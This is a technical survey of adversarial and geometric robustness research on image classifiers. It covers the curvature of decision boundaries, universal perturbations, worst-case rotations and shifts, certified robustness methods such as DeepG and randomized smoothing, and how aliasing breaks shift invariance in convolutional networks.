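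On ImageNet, a detector based on this average was over 95% accurate for GoogLeNet at its best threshold. It also recovered the original label of perturbed images in 92% of cases for GoogLeNet, 88% for CaffeNet and 74% for VGG-19. Its accuracy fell when Fawzi and colleagues made the perturbations two or five times longer, since a point well past the boundary gives little information about the boundary's curvature. The perturbations came from DeepFool, which is not designed to hide the curvature, so these figures do not show how well the detector would work against someone trying to evade it.

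### Shared directions and universal perturbations

Fawzi and colleagues tested whether the decision boundary curves strongly along the same directions near different images. They collected the most curved directions near 100 training images and extracted the ones that best summarized the collection. They then measured the curvature along these directions near 1,000 other images. The boundary curved far more along the leading directions than along random ones. These directions look like small patches of stripes when displayed as images.

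The first 200 shared directions span a subspace $S$ with about 6.5% of the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Noise inside $S$ changed LeNet's labels far more often than equally strong noise perpendicular to it. The table gives the share of a perturbation's length that lies in $S$.

| Perturbation | LeNet | Network in Network |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
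| Gradient of the image | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The value for random noise matches the chance level, $\sqrt{200/3072} \approx 0.25$. Adversarial perturbations lie in $S$ much more than chance predicts, and differences between images lie in it much less. The low value for image differences fits the finding that straight lines between images of the same class seldom cross a boundary.

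Fawzi and colleagues conclude that the curved directions are the ones to which the network is vulnerable, but their figures imply that much of this vulnerability would exist even if the boundary were flat. The shortest perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, so the unit normal's projection onto $S$ has length about 0.64. A random direction in $S$ has a typical inner product with the normal of $0.64/\sqrt{200}$, about 0.045, compared with about 0.014 for a random direction perpendicular to $S$. To cross a flat boundary, random noise would have to be about 22 times as long as the shortest perturbation if it lay in $S$, and about 70 times as long if it were perpendicular to $S$. Curvature may well widen this gap, but the experiment does not separate its effect from that of the normal's direction.

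Shared directions help to explain universal perturbations, which are single changes that alter a network's label on most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described them in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) and gave a geometric account in *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2018). If boundaries were flat, a fixed step would lead towards the boundary for some images and away from it for others. Positive curvature removes this obstacle. Suppose an image is at distance $r$ from a boundary that bends round it with curvature $\kappa$ along $v$. Even a step exactly parallel to the tangent plane then reaches the boundary, after a length of roughly

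$$s = \sqrt{\frac{2r}{\kappa}}.$$

With $r = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, the required step is about 4.5. A step of the same length in the opposite direction also reaches the boundary. If the boundary bends like this along the same $v$ near most images, one perturbation of moderate length is enough to change the classification of most of them.

This explanation requires positive curvature, because along a negatively curved direction the boundary recedes and a sideways step never meets it. The 2017 test of shared directions used absolute values, so it cannot show the sign of their curvature. A negative average curvature does not rule the explanation out, because a few strongly positive directions can exist among many slightly negative ones. Paiton and colleagues later found principal curvatures of both signs at every boundary point they examined, but did not test whether different images share the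 positively curved directions.

Image gradients connect these measurements to geometric transformations. An image's gradient records the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels, and shifting the image by a small amount $\tau$ changes it by about $\tau$ times this gradient. A network that tolerates small shifts must therefore tolerate perturbations along the gradient. Fawzi and colleagues point out that the gradient has no large component in $S$, and about 95% of its squared length lies outside. But the share is almost the same for random noise, so there is little sign that training has moved the sensitive directions away from shifts in particular.

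### Flattening the boundary

If strong curvature makes a network vulnerable, reducing it should make the network more robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues tested this in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2019). They added a curvature penalty to the training loss, estimating curvature from the difference between the gradients at two nearby points. The penalty made networks more resistant to adversarial perturbations, and adversarial training also reduced the curvature.

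However, the curvature in question was that of the loss, which can curve where the boundary is flat. For example, a linear classifier with two classes whose $F$ has a gradient of length 5 has a boundary with zero curvature. At the boundary, in the direction perpendicular to it, the usual cross-entropy loss still has a second derivative of $25/4 = 6.25$. Halving all the scores reduces this to about 1.6 without moving the boundary. A smoother loss is therefore weak evidence of a flatter boundary.

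Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary directly, comparing networks after ordinary and adversarial training. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. For each image, they searched for the shortest label-changing perturbation, then repeatedly for the shortest one perpendicular to all those already found, until they had 50. They required every perturbed image to have valid pixel values.

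The next table, converted from their published accuracies, shows how many images out of 100 change label within a given distance along the closest direction and along the tenth closest.

| Training | Length of perturbation | Closest direction | Tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 46 | 12 |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 98 | 89 |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 28 | 4 |
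| Adversarial | 1 | 60 | 19 |
| Adversarial | 2 | 97 | 81 |

The distance to the decision boundary grows slowly from one direction to the next, with most of the growth in the first few. For the ordinary network, a perturbation of length 0.25 reaches the boundary for nearly all images in the closest direction and for nine in ten in the tenth. People begin to notice the perturbations at about the twentieth direction for the adversarially trained network, and only beyond the fiftieth for the ordinary one.

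The boundary must bend noticeably in some directions at these distances to produce this result. In a linear classifier with ten classes, each region has at most nine flat sides, and a step perpendicular to all nine normals never changes the label. The search would therefore find at most nine directions, but it found 50 for every image. Those 50 are under 2% of the total, so the result is consistent with the earlier finding that the boundary is flat in most directions.

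Paiton and colleagues also sampled 100 random directions within each subspace to see whether the boundary is farther away between the perpendicular axes than along them. Usually it was not, and the distances rose smoothly as they added dimensions. This counts against the idea that adversarial images lie in isolated pockets or behind narrow spikes of the boundary. In a minority of cases, the boundary was much farther away between two axes than along either. The averages may also be somewhat low because they exclude boundary points with impossible pixel values, which removed up to 60% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network.

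The curvature measurements used 50 of the images, with ten boundary points for each. Most principal curvatures were small. Both signs occurred, and the average near ordinary images again tended to be negative. The boundary curved more strongly along the directions found by the search than along random ones. Adversarial training made the boundary markedly flatter, both near the perturbed images and at points between two test images of different classes. So the 2017 findings also hold for newer networks, and adversarial training is linked to a flatter boundary as well as a flatter loss.

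Training also mattered more than architecture. Paiton and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with a much larger network, a WideResNet-70-16. After ordinary training, images were almost equally far from the decision boundary in both networks. After adversarial training, they were farther from it in the larger network, but this gap was small compared with the difference between the two kinds of training. The curvature comparison used only ten images for the larger network. Both architectures also belong to the same family, so the experiment cannot show whether a vision transformer's boundary would have a similar shape.

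Adversarial training changed which classes border a region as well as the region's shape. In the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the mix of rival classes among the 50 directions around an image became more even for every class except birds and ships. In the larger network, it became more even for only six of the ten classes. A flatter boundary therefore does not necessarily put a cat's image nearest to the animals that a person would confuse it with.

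### Errors in the earlier formulas

Paiton and colleagues argue that previous studies computed curvature incorrectly. They tested the published formulas and their own on spheres, where every principal curvature must equal one over the radius, up to sign. Only their own gave the correct values.

Some of the errors are more serious than others. The formula of Poole and colleagues (2016) uses the $d$ by $d$ matrix $-PHP/\lVert\nabla F\rVert$ (up to sign), where $P$ removes the component along the normal. This matrix has $d$ eigenvalues, but the surface has only $d-1$ curvatures. The extra eigenvalue is zero and corresponds to the normal direction. For a sphere of radius $R$, the resulting error, averaged over all $d$ values, is $1/(Rd)$, which is exactly the size of every error that Paiton and colleagues report for this formula. The other eigenvalues are correct, and one extra zero among 3,072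 would hardly affect a CIFAR-10 measurement.

The version in Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis has a worse fault, which also appears in the 2017 paper as printed. It builds $P$ from the gradient itself instead of the gradient divided by its length. If the gradient has length 2, this matrix multiplies the normal by $1 - 4 = -3$ instead of removing it. The spurious value can be huge and distort an average over random directions. Readers cannot tell from the printed formula whether the code behind the 2017 measurements had the same error. The main qualitative findings from those measurements do not depend on it, since Paiton and colleagues also found mostly small curvatures with a negative bias, using a formula that passes the test.

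### Boundary volume and accuracy

Curvature describes the boundary at single points, whereas Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko measured how much boundary lies in a region of pixel space. They call this amount the boundary's volume. In two dimensions, it is the length of the boundary line. A winding boundary has more volume than a smooth one, so they expected networks with less boundary volume to be more accurate on new images.

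Random points are enough to estimate the area of a decision boundary. The points within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the boundary form a layer of thickness $2\varepsilon$, whose volume is about $2\varepsilon$ times the boundary's area. If a line of length 1 crosses a unit square, about 2% of random points lie within 0.01 of it. For a winding line of length 3, the share is about 6%. The precision depends on the number of points and not on the dimension, so the method is practical for images. Burfitt and colleagues classified 100,000 points per measurement and used the gradient sign method to check for a boundary within distance $\varepsilon$ of each point. This search can miss a boundary, so the results are lower bounds.

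In one study, researchers trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with different rates of dropout, using ten networks at each setting. Dropout switches off a random share of a layer's units at each training step to prevent overfitting. In convolutional networks, the volume near the training images was lowest at or slightly below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, the volume was lowest at a rate of about 0.3 and accuracy was best at 0.3 to 0.4. The volume around boundary points between images of different classes mostly rose with the dropout rate, even while accuracy was improving.

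That result is weaker than the abstract's claim that boundary volume is inversely proportional to accuracy. The measure also doesn't separate smoothness from distance, because the volume near training images falls if the boundary becomes smoother or moves farther away. And the number of passes through the data often rose with the dropout rate, so dropout was not the only change.

Fully connected networks, which have no convolution and treat all pixels alike, gave less consistent results. On MNIST, accuracy again peaked near the dropout level that minimized the boundary's volume around the training images. But as dropout increased, the boundary's volume between classes fell with one standard training algorithm and rose with another. On Fashion-MNIST, the volume around the training images kept falling as dropout increased, and accuracy peaked where the volume between classes was greatest. The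 CIFAR-10 results were noisy, with several small peaks in accuracy. A smaller boundary therefore accompanies better accuracy only for some architectures and only in some parts of pixel space.

### When sensitivity marks the boundary

Searching for boundary points is slow, and a map of the network's sensitivity can sometimes replace the search. Sensitivity here means the largest factor by which the network magnifies a very small change to its input. It often peaks near a decision boundary, where a small change to the input can change the predicted class. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, worked out when it must peak there and when it need not.

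The simplest case has two classes, each a round, normally distributed cloud of points with the same spread. A perfectly trained classifier gives the first class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-\alpha r})$, where $r$ is the signed distance from the boundary and $\alpha$ is larger when the clouds are farther apart or less spread out. The sensitivity of this probability to $r$ peaks exactly on the boundary. With $\alpha = 2$, it is 0.5 there and about 0.21 one unit away.

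With three such clouds at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the rule fails close to the point where all three classes meet. On the boundary between two classes, both have the same probability $a$ and the third has $1 - 2a$. Sensitivity peaks on the boundary where $a$ is above about 0.379 and has a local minimum there where $a$ is lower. The most sensitive direction still points straight across the boundary, so it is a more reliable guide to the boundary than the size of the sensitivity. A small trained network showed a minimum at $a = 0.35$ and a maximum at $a = 0.40$, as predicted.

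The sensitivity of the score before its conversion to a probability depends on the training loss. For two clouds, cross-entropy gives the score $\alpha r$, which has the same slope everywhere, so its sensitivity does not show where the boundary is. Training the score with squared error to match targets of −1 and 1 gives a classifier that assigns the same labels, but its score is again most sensitive at the boundary.

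The sensitivity of hidden layers can be an even less reliable guide to where the boundary lies. Panahi and colleagues describe a network with two features, $\tanh(x_1)$ and $\tanh(2(x_1 - 1))$, whose score uses only the first. The sensitivity of the features is 1.01 at the boundary, $x_1 = 0$, but 2.04 at $x_1 = 1$, because the unused feature changes rapidly there. They also devised extra training that suppresses such irrelevant changes. On a standard toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, it cut the share of test points with a higher hidden sensitivity than their nearest boundary point from 19.2% to 0.12%, with almost no change in accuracy. Their tests all used points in two dimensions, so it remains unknown how often high sensitivity gives the wrong location for the boundary in a real image classifier.

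## Worst-case rotations and shifts since 2017

An invariance score is hard to translate into degrees and pixels. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) instead fixed a range of rotations and shifts and measured a classifier's spatial robustness, the share of images it labels correctly even under the worst of them. Spatial robustness was very low for standard networks, and gradient search badly overestimated it. Researchers have since developed proofs of robustness that cover every angle in a range, though so far they work best on small images.

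### The worst of 775 settings

Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image's width in each direction. The largest shift was 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels on their ImageNet images, which were 299 pixels wide. A person can still easily recognize most objects after such a change. They tested each image on a grid of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, and counted it as correct only if the network labelled it correctly at all 775 combinations.

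They also tried two searches that need less computation. One picks ten settings at random and keeps the worst. The other starts from a random setting and takes 200 steps in the direction that raises the network's loss fastest. The table shows the accuracy of standard networks, including a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, under each test.

| Test | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
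| Original images | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random setting | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Gradient search | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of ten random settings | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Full grid | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

Even one random combination of rotation and shift lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by about 32 points, so these errors don't require an attacker. Most images were mislabelled at only a few of the combinations in the grid, but a substantial minority were mislabelled at a fifth of them or more.

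Rotations reduced accuracy more than shifts, and combining the two reduced it more than either alone. On MNIST, accuracy was 90% under the worst shift, 71% under the worst rotation, and 26% under the worst combination.

### Why gradient search fails

A one-parameter example shows how a gradient search can miss an error. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, a classifier mislabels an image when the loss exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Suppose the loss has four peaks as an image turns from −30 to 30 degrees: 0.4 at −20 degrees, 0.3 at −5, 0.5 at 9 and 1.1 at 23. Only the last peak is an error. It rises from a valley at 16 degrees and exceeds 0.69 between 20 and 26 degrees.

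A gradient search climbs whichever peak it starts on, so it finds the error only if it starts above 16 degrees. A random start does so with probability 14/60, or 23%. Testing ten random angles finds the error with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%, because each angle has a 10% chance of falling between 20 and 26 degrees. A grid with a point every 2 degrees is certain to find it.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of real images against angle and shift and found many low peaks where a gradient search can get stuck. MNIST had fewer peaks, but it had large flat areas where the search had no direction to follow. An image could also be mislabelled at one angle, correctly labelled at a larger one and mislabelled again beyond that. Gradient search works much better on pixel perturbations, probably because a search with thousands of free directions is less likely to get stuck than one with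 three.

Local peaks in the loss may not fully explain why the gradient search did poorly. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was slightly higher under the gradient search than under a single random rotation and shift, even though climbing from a random start should only raise the loss. The step size may have been a bad choice, and several restarts would probably have helped.

Scores from gradient methods such as ManiFool are therefore upper bounds on a network's invariance. ManiFool's scores came within 10% of those from a grid-based search on MNIST, but nobody made the same comparison on ImageNet, and local peaks are more common on photographs. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) introduces a method that needs no gradients. It uses Lipschitz theory to search the whole range of parameters, and the search provably converges for networks whose rate of change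 is bounded.

Gradients can also mislead close to the original image because of interpolation. If a white pixel (1) between two black ones (0) moves sideways by a fraction $t$ of a pixel, bilinear interpolation gives its old position the value $1 - |t|$. This value falls whichever way the pixel moves, but the slopes on the two sides average to zero. *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations* (Bounja and Sakat, 2026) shows that correcting for rotation and shift separately is not enough. If a rotation moves the white pixel right by 0.3 of a pixel and a shift moves it left by the same amount, it stays where it was, although each movement alone would have darkened it. On transformed copies of 256 photographs, accounting for the joint movement slightly reduced errors in predicting label changes, from 12.0% to 10.2%. Measuring the change directly along each combined direction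 did about as well (10.0%).

### Are black corners to blame?

The errors might come from the missing parts of the picture or the black areas rather than from the object's new position. Engstrom and colleagues tested both explanations.

To avoid losing any content, they placed each image on a larger black canvas and trained new networks on these padded images. Worst-case accuracy was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet. They also replaced the black areas with a mirror image of the nearby picture. The standard CIFAR-10 network then had a worst-case accuracy of 5.4%, compared with 8.1% for black filling in the same experiment. The main experiment gave 2.8%, a difference they do not explain. So neither lost content nor black corners can account for most of the drop.

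How the corners of rotated images were filled affected what networks learned from augmentation. A CIFAR-10 network trained on rotated images with black corners had a worst-case accuracy of 59.9% on test images with black corners, but 40.6% on those with mirrored corners. Training with mirrored corners produced a similar gap in the other direction. Part of the apparent tolerance to rotation therefore depended on the kind of corner used in training. Training with both kinds narrowed the gap, with worst-case accuracies of 57.0% for black corners and 52.6% for mirrored ones.

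### Harder training examples and voting

Ordinary augmentation applies one random transformation to a training image each time the image is used. Most random transformations do not cause errors, so the network is seldom trained on the ones that do. Engstrom and colleagues therefore drew ten random transformations of each image, ran the network on all of them and trained only on the one with the highest loss. This is adversarial training with a crude search instead of gradients. It took about six times as long as ordinary training, but a full grid search at every step would have taken hundreds of times as long.

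Their other remedy needs no retraining. The program classifies several copies of the test image, each randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5% of its size, and outputs the most common label. If an attacker has found a narrow range of angles that causes an error, most of the copies will fall outside it.

The next table gives accuracy on the original images and under the full grid. The wider training range was 40 degrees for rotations and about 13% of the image size for shifts.

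| Training | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, grid | CIFAR-10, grid with voting | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, grid | ImageNet, grid with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6 | 2.8 | 7.9 | 76.0 | 31.4 | 40.2 |
| Random | 90.0 | 58.9 | 69.7 | 66.0 | 32.9 | 44.5 |
| Random, wider range | 88.8 | 61.7 | 76.5 | 66.2 | 33.9 | 47.0 |
| Worst of ten | 91.3 | 69.2 | 77.3 | 76.1 | 52.8 | 56.5 |
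| Worst of ten, wider range | 91.0 | 71.2 | 81.5 | 74.6 | 50.2 | 56.2 |

On MNIST, random augmentation alone raised worst-case accuracy from 26% to 96%, and the best combination of methods reached 98%. On ImageNet, augmentation raised worst-case accuracy by less than 3 points and lowered accuracy on the original images by 10 points. Training on the worst of ten random transformations of each image raised worst-case accuracy by 21 points without that drop. Adding voting brought worst-case ImageNet accuracy to 56%, compared with 34% for the best network trained with augmentation alone.

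Voting works only if the network labels most nearby copies correctly. For the standard MNIST network, it lowered worst-case accuracy from 26% to 19%. If an attacker has already turned an image by 30 degrees, voting may turn it to 45, well outside the range of rotations in that network's training data. Voting also reduced the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on original images from 93% to 80%.

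### Adding pixel perturbations

Engstrom and colleagues found that adversarial training against pixel perturbations does not consistently help with rotations, even though it moves the decision boundary away from the images. Networks trained against perturbations with a limited $\ell_\infty$ norm had a worst-case accuracy of 1.2% on MNIST, compared with 26.0% for standard training, and 6.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.8%.

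They also searched for harmful pixel perturbations to images that were rotated and shifted. The losses in accuracy roughly added up. If the perturbation alone lowered accuracy by 20 points and the rotation and shift alone lowered it by 30, the combination would lower it by about 50. They concluded that the two kinds of robustness are largely independent, although later work proved that the two can conflict.

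### Bounding a pixel over a range of angles

Engstrom and colleagues tested a grid of transformations, with angles 2 degrees apart and ImageNet shifts 12 pixels apart. Their results are only upper bounds on spatial robustness, because a transformation between the grid points could fool the classifier. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because it counts only the images for which a proof covers the whole range of transformations.

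A program can check infinitely many rotated images at once by checking a simpler set that contains them all. In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) bound each pixel's value between two linear functions of the rotation angle. Their system, DeepG, finds these functions in three steps. In their example, an MNIST digit rotates by up to 45 degrees (about 0.785 radians), and a pixel that starts nearly white darkens as the angle increases.

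1. Sample a few angles and fit a line below the samples. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel's values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The closest line that stays at or below all five points passes through the first and last. Its slope is $(0.44 - 0.98)/0.6 = -0.9$, which gives $1.07 - 0.9\varphi$ at angle $\varphi$.
2. Find out how far this line can rise above the true value between or beyond the samples. It certainly does so at $\varphi = 0$, where it gives 1.07, because no pixel value exceeds 1. DeepG divides the range into pieces, measures the excess at the middle of each piece and adds the most that it could change before the piece ends. For instance, if the excess is 0.05 at the middle of a piece 0.02 radians wide and cannot change faster than 3 per radian, it is at most $0.05 + 3 \times 0.01 = 0.08$ anywhere in the piece. DeepG keeps splitting the worst piece until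 the bound is tight enough. For this pixel the search gave 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02.
3. Lower the line by both amounts. The result, $0.97 - 0.9\varphi$, is below the pixel's value at every angle in the range.

The same procedure with the inequalities reversed gives the upper line. A verifier then propagates the lines for all the pixels through the network, layer by layer. If the correct class's lowest possible score exceeds every other class's highest possible score, the verifier has proved the label correct for the whole range.

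Lines are better than constant bounds because they account for pixels changing together. Suppose a classifier's lead is the value of this pixel minus that of another, whose upper line is $0.75 - 0.9\varphi$. Subtracting the lines gives a lead of at least 0.22 at every angle. With constants, the first pixel could be as low as 0.26 and the second as high as 0.75, so the lead could be −0.49 and the proof fails. On MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, Balunović and colleagues certified 88% of the correctly classified images with lines and 7% with constants. On shifts of up to 2 pixels, the figures were 77% and 0%.

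A verifier can fail to certify an image even when no shift causes an error. In one test with shifts of up to 2 pixels, a random attack fooled an MNIST network trained with augmentation on 4% of images, but DeepG could certify only 46.5%, leaving about half the images undecided. DeepG's linear bounds also include many images that no shift can produce, and the verifier must prove that the network classifies those correctly too. For this reason, combining augmentation with adversarial training against pixel perturbations raised the certified share to 77%.

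### Faster and tighter bounds

Proofs are easier if the range is split into small pieces, because a pixel's value varies almost linearly over a small change of angle. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) uses a very large number of tiny pieces. It returns to constant bounds, which are quick enough to compute for that many pieces, and trains networks to suit them. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) keeps larger pieces but replaces each straight line with several joined segments that follow the pixel's value more closely.

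The newest of these systems is Super-DeepG, which Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) describe in *Certified geometric robustness*. They observed that the best line in DeepG's first step always touches at least one sample, so Super-DeepG computes the best line through each sample with a short formula and keeps the best of these, instead of running a general optimization program. It also replaces the repeated splitting in the second step with one fine, even division. Both changes let a graphics processor handle all the pixels at once.

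On MNIST, with rotations of up to 30 degrees split into 1-degree intervals, Super-DeepG certified all the test images that the network classified correctly, 98 of 100. It took 0.4 seconds per image, while DeepG took 211 seconds for the same result. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10 degrees, both methods certified 65 of 100 images, but Super-DeepG took 7.6 seconds per image and DeepG about 40 minutes. Part of the speedup comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor.

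The method with constant bounds remained competitive on networks trained for it. But on a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary adversarial training, it never certified more than 23% of images, however small the pieces were. Super-DeepG was also tested on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. There it certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, on a network with no special training for geometric changes.

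### Smoothing over angles

Large networks are hard to verify because the bounds loosen at every layer. Randomized smoothing avoids this by using only the network's outputs. It replaces the classifier with a vote over many randomly altered copies of the input, much as Engstrom and colleagues did. A theorem then limits how quickly the vote can change as the input changes.

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, apply this to angles. They rotate the image by random angles from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose the network gives the winning label with probability at least $p_A$ and any other label with probability at most $p_B$. If rotations combined exactly, the vote would then keep its winner for every rotation smaller than

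$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With $\sigma = 20$ degrees, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the formula gives $10 \times (1.28 + 1.28)$, or about 26 degrees. Turning the image first only slides the bell curve of angles along, so a small turn can shift only a limited share of the votes.

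The proof requires a turn of 15 degrees followed by another of 15 to give the same image as a single turn of 30. On a pixel grid it does not, because each turn interpolates and blurs the image again. Fischer and colleagues define the interpolation error as the difference

$$\epsilon = T_\beta(T_\gamma(x)) - T_{\beta+\gamma}(x),$$

where $T_\gamma$ is the attacker's rotation and $T_\beta$ the random one. If the length of this difference is at most $E$, a classifier that tolerates any pixel perturbation of length $E$ will give both images the same label. They obtain such a classifier by adding a second round of smoothing, this time with random noise on the pixels.

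The kind of guarantee depends on how Fischer and colleagues bound $E$. Measuring the error on known images takes less computation, and it supports a statement about accuracy on a test set, or one that holds with a certain probability for new images. A system in use, however, may receive an image that someone has already rotated and never see the original. For this case, they compute bounds on every original that could have produced the image, then take the largest error over all of them. This gives a guarantee for the individual image, but it is slow and the bounds are looser. On a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, they certified rotations of up to 30 degrees for 50% of inputs.

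### Smoothing between sampled angles

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, drop the random rotations and use only pixel noise. They rotate the image to many closely spaced angles and compute, for each copy, how large a pixel perturbation the smoothed classifier provably tolerates. If every rotated image in the range lies within that distance of one of the copies, the label cannot change within the range. This grid search does not require applying one rotation after another.

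Li and colleagues still have to bound how far the image moves between neighbouring angles. They place a finer set of angles between the first ones, measure the pixel distances there, and use a limit on the rate of change to cover what is left. The finer set requires only comparisons between images, so the computationally intensive voting happens only at the coarser angles. Pixels entering or leaving the corners would cause sudden jumps, so they also black out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the frame, and their rotation guarantees apply to the resulting round images.

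Shifts by whole pixels need no interpolation, so smoothing over the shifts works directly if the program fills the gap left by each shift with a reflection of the image. Li and colleagues certified 80.8% of CIFAR-10 images for shifts of up to 20 pixels and 50% of ImageNet images for shifts of up to 100 pixels.

The table compares certified accuracy for rotations. A statistical guarantee relies on votes estimated from a sample, so it has a small chance of being wrong (0.1% in Li and colleagues' tests).

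| Dataset | Largest rotation | Method | Guarantee | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30° | Cohen and colleagues | certain | 98 |
| MNIST | 50° | Li and colleagues | statistical | 97.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10° | Cohen and colleagues | certain | 65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10° | Li and colleagues | statistical | 70.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30° | Li and colleagues | statistical | 63.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 5° | Cohen and colleagues | certain | 18 |
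| ImageNet | 30° | Li and colleagues | statistical | 30.4 |

The difference between 65% and 70.6% on CIFAR-10 is not meaningful, because the networks differ and a share measured on 100 images is uncertain by about 9 points either way. Guarantees do differ clearly between datasets, covering nearly all MNIST digits over wide ranges but fewer than a third of ImageNet photographs.

Smoothing a network can make its robustness provable, but does not always increase it much. On CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 30 degrees, Li and colleagues' attacks reduced an ordinary network to 21.4% accuracy and their smoothed one only to 69.4%. On ImageNet, smoothing hardly helped, with accuracies under attack of 37.0% for the ordinary network and 37.8% for the smoothed one.

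None of the guarantees in the table covers the range of combined rotations and shifts that Engstrom and colleagues tested. Each added parameter multiplies the number of pieces or sampled settings needed. If a rotation needs 500 settings and each direction of shift needs 50, the combination needs 1.25 million. For such ranges, a grid search is still the practical test, and its result remains an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

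## Why convolutional networks are not shift-invariant: work since 2018

Engstrom and colleagues searched for the most harmful shift, whereas Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, moved photographs by one pixel without such a search. In the worst case, a network changed its label on almost 30% of them. The main cause is that convolutional networks discard most positions in their feature maps to save computation. Newer designs fix this step, and some are exactly invariant to circular shifts, in which whatever leaves one edge of the image re-enters at the opposite edge. A moving camera does not produce circular shifts, so the guarantees do not apply to it.

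### Changes of one pixel

Azulay and Weiss used 1,000 random ImageNet images to test six trained networks: two versions each of VGG16 and ResNet50, an InceptionResNetV2 and a DenseNet121. They made one-pixel changes in four ways.

- Cut a random square out of the photograph and resize it to fit the network. Then move the square by one pixel diagonally and do the same again.
- Shrink the photograph until its shorter side is 100 pixels, place it at random in a black frame of 224 by 224 pixels, and move it by one pixel.
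- Do the same, but fill the frame with colours blended from the nearby picture.
- Leave the small photograph in place and enlarge it by one pixel.

People cannot tell the two images in any of these pairs apart. For VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, moving the cropping square changed 5% to 14% of the labels, and moving the photograph in its black frame changed 11% to 29%. The black-frame rates for the two versions of ResNet50, which came from different software libraries, were 29% and 20%, so the architecture alone does not determine the rate.

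A label can flip merely because two classes were almost tied, so Azulay and Weiss also measured how much the top class's probability changed. In the black frame it changed by 3 to 9 percentage points on average, which suggests that near-ties do not fully explain the flips.

### Subsampling and aliasing

Without subsampling, a convolutional network's feature maps would shift with the image. Many networks, including ResNet50, end by averaging each map over all positions. A shift would not change that average, provided nothing was lost at the edges, so the network would be shift-invariant.

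But most networks also contain layers with a stride of 2, which keep only every second value in each direction. Take a circular signal of four values, $(0,1,0,0)$. Keeping every second value, counted from the first, gives $(0,0)$. If the signal moves one place to the right, it becomes $(0,0,1,0)$, and the same rule gives $(0,1)$. The sums are now 0 and 1, so averaging over positions no longer removes the effect of the shift.

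The sampling theorem describes when this happens. It states that samples capture a signal fully only if they are taken at least twice per cycle of its highest frequency. A wave too fine for the samples appears in them as a coarser wave that was not in the signal, which is called aliasing. The finest wave on a pixel grid is the alternating pattern $(1,-1,1,-1)$. Keeping every second value turns it into the constant $(1,1)$, or $(-1,-1)$ if the pattern is first shifted by one place. The signal $(0,1,0,0)$ has a mean of 1/4 and contains the alternating pattern with strength −1/4, so the two cancel in the kept values. After the shift, the strength is +1/4 and they add.

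Blurring before subsampling removes the alternating pattern. With weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the signal $(0,1,0,0)$ becomes $(1/4,1/2,1/4,0)$, and subsampling keeps $(1/4,1/4)$. The shifted signal gives $(0,1/2)$. Both pairs sum to 1/2, so the average over positions is again the same for both signals.

Azulay and Weiss prove the general rule. Let $r(x)$ be a feature's response at position $x$, and let $x_i$ be the positions that survive subsampling. If the response contains no frequencies too high for these samples, a fixed interpolation rule $B$ recovers it everywhere, and

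$$\sum_x r(x) = \sum_x \sum_i B(x-x_i)\,r(x_i) = K \sum_i r(x_i),$$

where $K$ is a constant. A shift does not change the sum on the left, so it cannot change the sum of the kept values either.

This protection ends at the next nonlinear step. In the example, the blurred samples $(1/4,1/4)$ and $(0,1/2)$ have equal sums but different maxima. If the next layer subtracts 1/4 and applies ReLU, they become $(0,0)$ and $(0,1/4)$, and their sums differ again. One sufficient blur would protect everything after it if the network were purely linear, but in a real network each nonlinearity can create new high frequencies, depending on the learned weights.

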